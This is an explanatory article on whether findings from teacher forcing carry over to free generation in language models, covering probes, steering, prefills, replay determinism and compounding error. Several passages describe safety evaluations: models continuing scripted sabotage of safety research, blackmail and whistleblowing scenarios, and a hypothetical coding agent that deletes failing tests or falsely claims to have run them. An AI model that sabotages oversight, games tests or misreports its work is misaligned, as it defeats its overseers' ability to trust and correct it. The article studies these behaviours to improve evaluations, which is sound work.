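# Do findings made under teacher forcing hold when a language model generates freely?

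## What teacher forcing and free generation are, and where they can differ

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Under teacher forcing, a researcher feeds the model a fixed text and records what it predicts or computes internally at each position. The text continues as written, whatever the model predicts. In free generation, the model picks each next piece of text itself and continues from there, as chatbots and coding agents do. Much of the research on how models work and whether they are safe uses teacher forcing or starts from text the model didn't write, because a fixed text is easy to reuse and can depict events that rarely arise on their own.

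### Predicting one token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix, meaning all the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Multiplying such probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

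$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Each factor has a prefix to the right of the bar. Teacher forcing and free generation differ in how that prefix gets filled.

Teacher forcing fills the prefix from a text that already exists. The term comes from training, and researchers usually credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989). At each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct one. The procedure then discards the prediction and adds the correct token to the prefix. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game that Claude Shannon devised around 1950. A player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and learns the right letter after every miss, so each guess starts from correct text. In Shannon's example, the player had to be told R, O and O before guessing the M of "ROOM".

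In measurement, "teacher forcing" has a wider sense, because the fixed text need not be correct. Running a model over a transcript full of mistakes to see what it computes there also counts.

In free generation, the model's own output extends the prefix. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a random draw selects one token according to them, and that token is added to the prefix. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding replaces the random draw by always taking the most probable token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the toy example rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

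Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, define an error measure for each procedure. Take a question $X$ with a correct worked answer $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and let $f$ be the model's choice of next token. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\text{teacher-forced error}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(X,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\neq z_t\big]$$

$$\text{end-to-end error}=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat z_T\neq z_T\big],\quad\text{where }\hat z_t=f(X,\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_{t-1})$$

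The first formula evaluates each step given the correct history. The second lets the model continue from its own steps $\hat z$ and evaluates only the final result, so the two need not agree. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) describes the common concern that a model trained only on correct text may behave oddly when given its own tokens as input. The loss of quality attributed to this is called exposure bias. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) treats exposure bias as a claim about prefixes and tests it by swapping them.

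### One question, run both ways

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the question "Where does Mike work?", with the reference answer "Illinois Institute of Technology". Suppose each word is one token and a model wrongly favours "Massachusetts" as the first word.

| Step | Teacher forcing: the question, then… | Top prediction | Free generation: the question, then… | Token written |
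|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing yet) | Massachusetts (wrong) | (nothing yet) | Massachusetts |
| 2 | Illinois | Institute (right) | Massachusetts | Institute |
| 3 | Illinois Institute | of (right) | Massachusetts Institute | of |
| 4 | Illinois Institute of | Technology (right) | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology |

The model gets three of the four tokens right under teacher forcing, a score of 75%, but names the wrong employer when it generates freely. Only the first token, "Illinois", depends on knowing the fact. Once the reference text has supplied it, the model can predict the other three from ordinary fluency.

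The probability that a model writes the whole reference answer is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives "Illinois" a probability of 0.10 and the next three words 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99 (invented figures), the product is about 0.088, so it would write the reference answer roughly one time in eleven. Averaging over tokens obscures this, because high scores on the three easy words offset the low score on "Illinois", the word that matters.

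Real data show the same thing. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 factual questions to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and had a second model judge whether its freely written answers agreed with the reference. About a third did. Teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, where the model evidently lacked the fact, so it barely separated facts the model had from facts it lacked. Exact matching of generated answers also works poorly. None of the wrong answers matched the reference string, which is close to guaranteed because they had already been judged wrong, but only 0.5% of the right answers matched it, because the model worded them differently.

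Other teacher-forced results do hold in free generation. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) studies models that fill in several characters of a text at each step, and compares rules for choosing which positions to fill. In the teacher-forced runs, the true characters replaced the model's guesses after every step. When the models instead started from nothing and kept their own characters, the rules ranked in the same order.

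### Activations, probes, steering and prefills

Many findings are about a model's internals rather than its output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and these vectors are called the model's activations. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, according to the same textbook's chapter on *Transformers*, so it produces about two million of these numbers per token.

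A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum, $w\cdot h+b$, from an activation $h$ and outputs "deceptive" if the result is above zero. A researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, and scripted text is useful here because its writer knows the correct label. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

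Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The researcher picks a direction $v$ associated with some behaviour and replaces the activation $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method in *REACT* (2026) does this at most once per answer. In its main setting, an 8-billion-parameter model begins reasoning unaided, a gate checks one activation, and if the gate opens, the method adds a vector at layer 20 at that position only. The model then generates the rest of its reasoning and its answer normally. A test on a fixed text would miss part of the effect, because the later tokens are already in place and steering cannot change them.

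A prefill is a passage that a researcher places in the assistant's turn for the model to continue as if it had written it. Prefilling mixes teacher forcing and free generation, because the model generates freely from a prefix that it did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) insert prefills in three places: the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its visible answer, and an earlier turn of the conversation. In one example, they give Claude Opus 4.5, which by default prefers indie games to blockbusters, an opening that praises blockbusters. The model finishes the thought but then says it prefers indie games.

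Safety claims can rest on tests that mix supplied text with free generation. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company. In one test, they gave the model opportunities for sabotage and observed what it did. The other was a continuation evaluation, which AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes as testing whether the model carries on when the prior reasoning and actions already form the start of an attempt to sabotage safety research. A low rate of carrying on is evidence that the model would drop such a plan, but the plan in the test was scripted. Wang and colleagues, who ran a similar test, point out that if a model can tell that the earlier turns did not come from it, developers cannot rule out that it would continue misconduct it recognises as its own.

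### Why replaying a transcript gives the same activations

A causal transformer, the standard left-to-right kind, is in the same state whether it is reading a text or writing that same text.

Attention is the only part of the network that brings in information from other tokens. Under teacher forcing the whole text is present at once, so a token could in principle draw on the ones after it. A mask prevents this. It sets the attention score for every later token to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exactly zero. The activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ is therefore a function of the tokens up to that point and of nothing else:

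$$h_i^{(\ell)}=F^{(\ell)}(w_1,\dots,w_i)$$

A language model's activations depend on its weights and the tokens it processes, not on how those tokens were chosen. For example, during free generation, a random draw picks the fortieth token of an answer. The model then takes that token as input and computes its activations from tokens 1 to 40. It stores the vectors that later tokens will need from this position in the KV cache and reuses them unchanged for the rest of the answer. On replay, the model processes the full transcript in one parallel pass, but position 40 still has access only to tokens 1 to 40. Because the inputs and weights are the same, the activations are also the same, apart from small rounding differences.

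So a researcher can save a model's own transcripts, run a probe over them later, and get essentially the same readings it would have given during generation. A single pass over finished text is not in itself a reason to doubt a finding.

The argument holds only if the replay is exact, including the system prompt, any hidden reasoning and every formatting marker. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them, and that these tags were visible only in the raw requests. The activations will also differ if the researcher steers the model during generation but doesn't add the same steering vector during the replay.

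What remains as a difference between the two conditions is which prefixes occur, and this can matter a good deal with the weights held fixed. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) took a model and a version of it improved by self-training, had each write partial solutions to 107 mathematics problems, and let the original model finish them. Continuing its own partial solutions, it reached 55.37% accuracy. From the improved version's, it reached 69.16%. Anyone who had tested the original model only on the borrowed openings would have overrated it by almost 14 points. (The gain was concentrated on problems where the original model's own partial solutions were shorter, so some of it may come down to length.)

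### Where prefixes come from

Researchers draw prefixes from several sources, which stand at different distances from what a model meets in use. From farthest to nearest:

1. **Human reference text**, such as an answer key or a web page. Its wording, length and mistakes are those of people.
2. **Another model's text.** It has the form of an assistant's answer, with another model's habits of phrasing and reasoning.
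3. **Handwritten insertions.** A researcher writes a sentence or two into a transcript that is otherwise the model's own. The inserted words may be quite foreign, but most of the prefix is not.
4. **The model's own text from another context.** In one experiment, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, took reasoning that a model had written with a hint in the prompt and moved it under the same question without the hint. The model wrote every sentence, but what prompted some of them is gone.
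5. **The model's own text in this context**, or on-policy text. This matches use as long as the prompts and sampling settings do.

The order is rough, and the differences in the middle of it may not matter much. Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to deter blackmail into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone, and looked at the text right around the insertion. Sentences from other models had no effect there in 26.1% of cases, handwritten ones in 24.5%, and the model's own sentences from other runs in 27.6%. Sentences the model produced at that very point (on-policy sentences) had no effect in only 11.4%. In a second scenario, about whistleblowing, handwritten sentences had no effect in 14.0% of cases, the model's own sentences from elsewhere in 17.8%, and on-policy sentences in 7.1%. These results suggest that sentences are much more likely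 to have an effect when the model produces them at the point of insertion, and that reusing its sentences from another run offers little advantage.

Even on-policy sentences can mislead if a researcher selects them. To get a sentence expressing doubt, for example, the experimenters sampled many candidates and kept those that did. The model wrote each one in place, but doubt may be far more common in the experiment than it would be if the model generated freely.

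### Two ways a result can fail to carry over

Findings under teacher forcing can differ from those under free generation in two ways. First, the test can contain a different mix of situations than occurs in use, as with that excess of doubt. Second, the model can respond differently to a similar situation because it did not generate the preceding text.

The two can be separated on paper. Let $s$ stand for a kind of situation, such as "the assistant has begun to sabotage the task", and let $p_{\text{use}}(s)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(s)$ be how often it comes up in use and in the test. Let $r_{\text{own}}(s)$ be how often the model then shows the behaviour in question if it wrote the preceding text, and $r_{\text{other}}(s)$ how often if somebody else did. The gap between use and test is

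$$\sum_s p_{\text{use}}\,r_{\text{own}}-\sum_s p_{\text{test}}\,r_{\text{other}}=\underbrace{\sum_s (p_{\text{use}}-p_{\text{test}})\,r_{\text{other}}}_{\text{different mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_s p_{\text{use}}\,(r_{\text{own}}-r_{\text{other}})}_{\text{different response}}$$

A hypothetical example shows why the two errors should be kept separate. Suppose a model starts sabotage on its own in one transcript out of 1,000, and carries on in 40% of those cases. The true rate of continued sabotage is then 0.001 × 0.40, or 0.04% of transcripts. A continuation evaluation instead gives the model an opening in which sabotage has already started, and the model carries on in 5% of cases. That 5% is much too high as a forecast for use, because the situation is rare. Correcting for rarity gives 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.005%, which is one-eighth of the true rate, because the model carries on less often when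 it didn't write the opening itself.

Reweighting can correct the mix of situations in a test if the test includes the situations that matter and we know how often they arise. It can't correct for a difference in how the model responds to its own text and to text it didn't write. Measuring that difference requires the model's own text from comparable situations, and there may be hardly any for serious misconduct. Wang and colleagues struggled to get models to produce such transcripts themselves, so they had no controls for their continuation test.

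The second failure is consistent with the replay argument. Identical tokens give identical activations whoever wrote them, but two texts can describe the same situation in different tokens, and that difference can be enough to affect the model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models predict the next token with more confidence when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. How much of the gap counts as "different response" therefore depends on how finely the situation is described. If it is described down to the last token, the second term is zero and the whole gap comes from differences in the mix.

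## Designing a comparison between scripted and sampled prefixes

Researchers can check a result from scripted prefixes directly by measuring the same thing on prefixes the model wrote itself and comparing the results. Most of the effort is in making sure that any difference comes from the prefixes and not from the prompts, the grader or the software.

A developer might want to know how often a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, will delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. The developer already has transcripts that another model wrote.

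### The quantity wanted in use

Write $h$ for a prefix and $f(h)$ for the quantity of interest at that point, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the coding agent, $f(h)$ is the probability that its next action deletes a failing test. Elsewhere it might be a probe's output or the model's accuracy on the next step. Let $P$ be the distribution of prefixes that the agent produces in use, and $Q$ the distribution in the scripts. The developer wants the average on the left and has the one on the right:

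$$\theta_{\text{use}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}[f(h)]\qquad\qquad\theta_{\text{script}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]$$

The function $f$ is the same in both averages because the model is the same. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, defines a similar pair of averages for alignment audits and points out that a fixed set of answers cannot show how often a model would ask a clarifying question instead of answering.

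Specifying $P$ means choosing the prompts, the system prompt, the tools and the temperature, and these choices are easy to overlook. The results also depend on the unit of analysis. If the agent deletes a test in 1% of its actions and takes 30 actions per task, about 26% of tasks contain a deletion, assuming the actions are independent. Averaging over tokens gives a 5,000-token transcript fifty times the weight of a 100-token one.

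### Collecting and grading the transcripts

The developer then runs the agent several times on each realistic prompt, with the settings it will use in deployment. The scripts should start from the same prompts, or differences between tasks will affect the gap between scripted and sampled results. The developer also saves the token IDs as well as the displayed text, because converting text back into tokens can split it differently, and keeps the probabilities that the software assigned during generation for the replay check described below.

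To estimate $f(h)$ for a behaviour, the developer cuts a transcript at $h$ and lets the agent continue several times. The developer uses the same number of continuations and the same stopping rule for both kinds of prefix. A grader, often another language model, labels each continuation. The grader's version, instructions and threshold should stay the same throughout, and it should judge only what the agent wrote after the cut, because otherwise it may count the script's misconduct as the agent's.

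A frozen grader can still have different error rates on the two sets. Suppose the agent deletes tests in 5% of cases after either kind of prefix, but the grader catches 90% of deletions after scripts and only 60% after the agent's own text, because the agent explains them more plausibly there. The measured rates are then 4.5% and 3.0%, and the 1.5-point gap comes entirely from grader error. Hand-labelling a random sample from each set, including cases the grader passed, would reveal the difference in error rates.

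### Changing one thing at a time

A script usually differs from the agent's own transcripts in author, content, length and formatting at once. The borrowed openings in *A Model Can Help Itself*, for instance, may have helped partly because of their length. Separate comparisons help isolate each factor.

| Factor | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Another model rewords the agent's messages | Events, approximate length, formatting |
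| Content | One history contains an earlier lapse, the other does not | Prompt, author, approximate length, formatting |
| Length | Add or remove harmless turns | The events that matter, author, formatting |
| Formatting | Role markers, spacing, hidden tags | Every visible word |

These separations are imperfect, because rewording a message always changes its content a little. The factors can also interact. Say the agent misbehaves after 1% of clean histories whoever wrote them, but after 20% of its own lapses and only 8% of another model's. A test of authorship on clean histories would find no effect and miss a 12-point one. It is therefore worth crossing author with content, at least for the content the result is about. (A corrected-history control, which replaces a model's mistakes and leaves the rest of its text alone, is a content comparison of this kind.)

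### How uncertain the gap is

Tokens from one transcript share a topic, a style and often a mistake, so they are not independent observations. With $n$ transcripts of $m$ tokens each, variance $\sigma^2$ per token, and a correlation $\rho$ between tokens in the same transcript, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Suppose there are 200 transcripts of 500 tokens each, and measurements on tokens within a transcript have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the mean is then 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.1 = 50.9 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. The 100,000 tokens are therefore worth about 1,960 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the correlation is about one-seventh of the correct size.

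The simplest remedy is to average within each prompt and treat prompts as the data points. If both sets use the same prompts, the researcher can compute the standard error from the difference between the two averages for each prompt. If the differences across 100 prompts have a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9 points. That result does not show that the gap is zero, and reporting it as "no significant difference" would hide a possible gap of 9 points. Rare behaviour needs even more data, because 300 independent transcripts without a single deletion are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

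### Why the general bound rarely reassures

There is a mathematical limit on how far apart the two averages can be. For any $f$ between 0 and 1,

$$|\theta_{\text{use}}-\theta_{\text{script}}|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_h|P(h)-Q(h)|$$

The total variation distance, TV, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no prefix in common. The bound holds because the differences $P(h)-Q(h)$ add up to zero, so the positive ones sum to TV and the negative ones to −TV. The gap is largest when $f$ equals 1 wherever the difference is positive and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals TV. Razeghi states the bound with an extra factor of two, which is unnecessary for a quantity between 0 and 1.

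The bound covers that worst case, which real measurements seldom resemble. If every script has two spaces after each full stop and the agent never types two, TV is 1, even if spacing has no effect on what the agent does. Longer prefixes make the problem worse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare two slightly different versions of a model during training. If their next-token distributions are never more than $\epsilon$ apart, the distributions of prefixes before token $t$ are at most $\min(1,(t-1)\epsilon)$ apart. With $\epsilon=0.005$, that limit reaches 1 at token 201 and no longer rules out any possible distance.

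Even when the total variation distance between scripted and sampled prefixes is small, a scripted test can greatly underestimate the rate of a rare behaviour. If the distance is 0.02 and the misconduct rate on scripted prefixes is 0.1%, the rate in use could be as high as 2.1%.

### When reweighting repairs the gap

A more useful calculation looks at the features of a prefix that the behaviour depends on. Suppose the agent misbehaves after 1% of clean histories and after 20% of histories with an earlier lapse, such as claiming to have run a test that it skipped. If 10% of real histories contain a lapse, the true rate is

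$$0.90\times1\%+0.10\times20\%=2.9\%$$

Scripts with only clean histories give a rate of 1%, and scripts with only lapsed histories give a rate of 20%. Both figures are correct for the histories they cover, but they differ from the 2.9% rate under sampled histories by 1.9 and 17.1 points. The total variation bound, which considers only whether a history contains a lapse, allows errors of up to 10 and 90 points.

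If half the scripts contain a lapse, the raw average is 10.5%. The developer can correct this by multiplying each clean result by 0.90/0.50 and each lapsed result by 0.10/0.50 before averaging, which recovers 2.9%. The correction requires knowing that 10% of real histories contain a lapse. The developer still needs on-policy transcripts to estimate that share, but fewer of them, because labelling lapses takes much less data than waiting for rare misconduct. With 500 independent transcripts, the estimated share would be roughly 10%, give or take 2.6 points, and the estimated misconduct rate would fall between 2.4% and 3.4% if the two conditional rates were known exactly.

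Reweighting cannot fix the all-clean scripts, because they contain no histories with lapses to weight up. It also cannot correct for the agent responding differently to scripted text than to its own. If the agent misbehaves after 20% of its own lapses but only 5% of scripted ones, the reweighted estimate is 1.4%, less than half the true rate. Reweighting can also fail when the label for lapses is too coarse. Scripts might contain mostly flagrant lapses while the agent's own are mostly minor, and correcting the overall share of lapses would not remove that difference.

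### Importance weights and long texts

In principle a researcher can avoid choosing labels by weighting each prefix according to how much more likely it is in use than in the scripts. If the agent $\pi$ and the scriptwriting model $\mu$ start from the same prompts, and nothing but the models adds text, the weight is a product over tokens:

$$\theta_{\text{use}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[w(h)\,f(h)\big],\qquad w(h)=\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

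Importance weighting can correct for the difference between scripted and sampled prefixes. The corrected estimate is right on average if the scripts could have contained every prefix that occurs in use. The method also requires the probability that the scriptwriter gave to each token, which is unknown for text written by people.

This weighting works poorly for long scripts. If the agent assigns every token of a script a probability 5% higher than the scriptwriter did, the ratio is 1.05 per token, and over 200 tokens the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. With a ratio of 0.95, the weight is about 0.000035. A single script with a weight of 17,000 would outweigh thousands of others.

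Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in practice, so the loss in effective sample size depends on their spread. Suppose each token's ratio is independently 1.05 or 0.95 with equal chance. Then 10,000 scripts of 200 tokens are equivalent to about 6,000 unweighted ones, which is tolerable. If the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8 instead, 10,000 scripts are equivalent to about four.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the curse of horizon. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the estimates are unbiased but the variance of the weights may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Common refinements don't reliably avoid this problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that a popular lower-variance version, which accepts some bias, can also need exponentially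 many transcripts. Capping the largest weights limits the variance but also introduces bias.

Training software for language models often uses a separate ratio for each token, but this does not fix the problem here, which is the distribution of prefixes. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that such a ratio corrects only the choice of the next token after a given prefix and leaves the distribution of prefixes unchanged.

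*OTROPE* (2026) reweights old responses without using likelihood ratios, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids them by training a separate model to simulate the transcripts a new agent would produce. These methods are most attractive when running the agent is costly or dangerous. Otherwise, sampling fresh transcripts is simpler and relies on fewer assumptions. An agent's prefix also includes replies from tools and users, so errors in simulating those replies can make a forecast wrong.

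### Checking that a replay matches the original

Replaying exactly the same tokens reproduces the original run only up to rounding. Hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this affects users. A server batches several people's requests, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, so one person's result depends on how busy the server is. The order can also differ between generation, which computes the 1,000th token with 999 earlier ones in the cache, and replay, which processes all 1,000 in one pass.

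The company asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, which should give the same answer every time, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. Such software still gives different results on different types of graphics processor, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

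Small differences do more harm when the model writes new text, because one changed token can change everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With greedy decoding, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic.

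A replay keeps the tokens fixed, so its errors cannot compound in this way. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) isolated the shifts in probability by comparing 50 runs only up to the point where their texts diverged. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large shifts occurred where several tokens were plausible, mostly at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and these uncertain positions are often the ones researchers want to study.

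Mixture-of-experts models are harder to replay because a rounding difference can change which parts of the model process a token. At each layer, a router scores many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them, so a tiny numerical change can alter the selection when scores are close. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and replayed them in another. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to different experts in at least one layer.

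In a closely related comparison, Yu and colleagues compared teacher-forced readings in one program with next-token predictions in another. In an ordinary model, the differences in log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.079, or a factor of about 1.08 in probability. In a mixture-of-experts model, the standard deviation was 0.336, a factor of 1.4. These figures cover up to 256 candidate tokens at each position, most of them unlikely, so the log-probability of the token actually written will usually shift less.

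In Ma and colleagues' test, recording the router's choices during generation and reusing them in the replay roughly halved the divergence between the two programs' probabilities and brought it close to that of an ordinary model. *Relax* (2026) reports a smaller reduction in mismatch from the same method, about 38%. The best match comes from *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which combined recorded routing with 32-bit arithmetic for selected operations and reached a correlation above 0.9996 between original and replayed probabilities.

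A researcher can't tell from these measurements how far a particular probe's reading will move, but can find out by recording the probe's output during generation for a few hundred transcripts, replaying the transcripts and comparing the readings. A sudden large mismatch from one position onwards suggests a missing tag or a different token. Small scattered mismatches are more likely to come from rounding. If the typical mismatch is 0.02 and the gap between scripted and sampled prefixes is 0.03, the researcher should fix the replay before interpreting the gap. Running both sets of prefixes through the same software removes some of the problem, but a threshold chosen on replays may still perform differently on the live system.

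### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Random sampling can hide the effect of a change. If an answer differs after a researcher adds a steering vector, the cause may be the vector or a new random draw. Using the same random draws with and without the vector helps to tell these causes apart.

A common way to sample is the Gumbel-max method. It gives every token in the vocabulary a random number $u_t(v)$ from a fixed bell-like distribution, adds it to the token's log-probability, and picks the highest total:

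$$y_t=\arg\max_v\big[\log p(v\mid y_{<t})+u_t(v)\big]$$

This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. In the toy example where "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" 0.33, noise of 0.2 for "all" and 0.9 for "the" gives totals of −0.62 and −0.21, so the model writes "the" if the other two words draw low numbers. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.20 and the noise stays the same, the totals become −0.31 and −0.71, and the model writes "all". The intervention caused the change of word, since nothing else changed.

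Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, extend the idea to existing text. Their algorithm draws noise values that would have led the original model to write exactly that text, then reuses them to generate a counterfactual version from the altered model. They tested it on a change intended to make GPT2-XL, an older small model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Continuations of random Wikipedia sentences should have stayed the same, but the typical one differed by 10–15%, measured in text edits. Among sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome.

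These counterfactuals depend on an assumption about the sampler. Two sampling methods can assign the same probabilities to tokens and still produce different counterfactuals from the same original text. A claim about what one particular answer would have been is therefore weaker than a claim about averages. Resampling, which draws fresh noise many times from the same point, estimates how often something happens without needing the assumption.

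For averages, shared noise mainly saves computation. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use it to compare models, but their formula applies equally to scores $R_a$ and $R_b$ from two kinds of prefix:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R_a-R_b)=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R_a-R_b)+2\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R_a,R_b)$$

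If the same random draws tend to produce success or failure in both conditions, the covariance is positive, so the difference is less noisy, though its average stays the same. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare closely related models, but saved essentially none with very different ones. When comparing prefixes, the shared noise should start at the cut, so that both continuations use the same random numbers even if the prefixes differ in length. Fixing the random seed achieves this only if the software consumes random numbers identically in both runs, and, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed does not determine rounding.

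Shared noise can change the result when a judge picks the better of two answers, because it makes similar models tie more often. In one ranking by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it ranked joint first under separate noise, but the original ranked first alone under shared noise.

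## Measuring how errors build up over a long generation

A model that picks the wrong next token once in a thousand tries scores very well under teacher forcing. Whether it also writes good long texts depends on how well it continues from a prefix that contains a mistake. Each mistake could spoil everything after it in the worst case, while in the best case the model recovers at once and the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

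### The quadratic bound

The worst case comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. A car that learns to steer from a good driver's recordings sees few examples of getting back onto the road, because the driver seldom left it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and in the situations the expert gets into, the learner departs from the expert's action a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Then the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

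$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon$$

The derivation is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance of a mistake at step $t$ in the expert's situations, so that the $\epsilon_t$ sum to $T\epsilon$. Until its first mistake the learner is in exactly those situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on the learner may be somewhere its training never covered, and each remaining step can cost up to 1. The extra cost is therefore at most

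$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t=T^2\epsilon$$

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, if mistakes only add up, the expected total is 0.1, while the bound allows 10. Some tasks come close to the bound. For example, Ross and colleagues cite a sequence task from Kääriäinen (2006), whose formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes at these settings. The formula fits a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses the effect.

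For a language model, the expert is whoever wrote the training text, the situations are prefixes and the actions are tokens. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is equivalent to this kind of imitation, and that the total error in generation lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. Measuring $\epsilon$ under teacher forcing does not determine where in this wide range a model falls.

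The range of possible extra cost is narrower when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that if one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost of letting the expert finish the task, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner's own actions lead to, which a researcher can measure only by letting the learner act. Their training method, DAgger, repeatedly lets the learner act, has the expert label each situation with the right action, and trains the learner on everything collected so far.

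*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakens the case for quadratic growth. It studies learners trained, as language models are, on the negative log-probability of each correct action. Summed over a demonstration, this loss covers the whole sequence, so training limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in it. Because a departure adds at most $T$ to the total error, the upper bound on that error after training on $n$ demonstrations is proportional to $T/n$, compared with $T^2/n$ in the older analysis.

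The older bound still holds, so a researcher who knows only that $\epsilon$ is 0.001 can still face the worst case. The improvement also requires a deterministic expert and a learner that can represent that expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Determinism is a poor fit for language, since people continue the same sentence in many ways. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though a condition similar to recoverability makes the growth linear again. In their experiments, performance on a simulated walking task did not get worse with length, and small language-generation tests gave mostly similar results, with some complications.

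### The exposure-bias dispute

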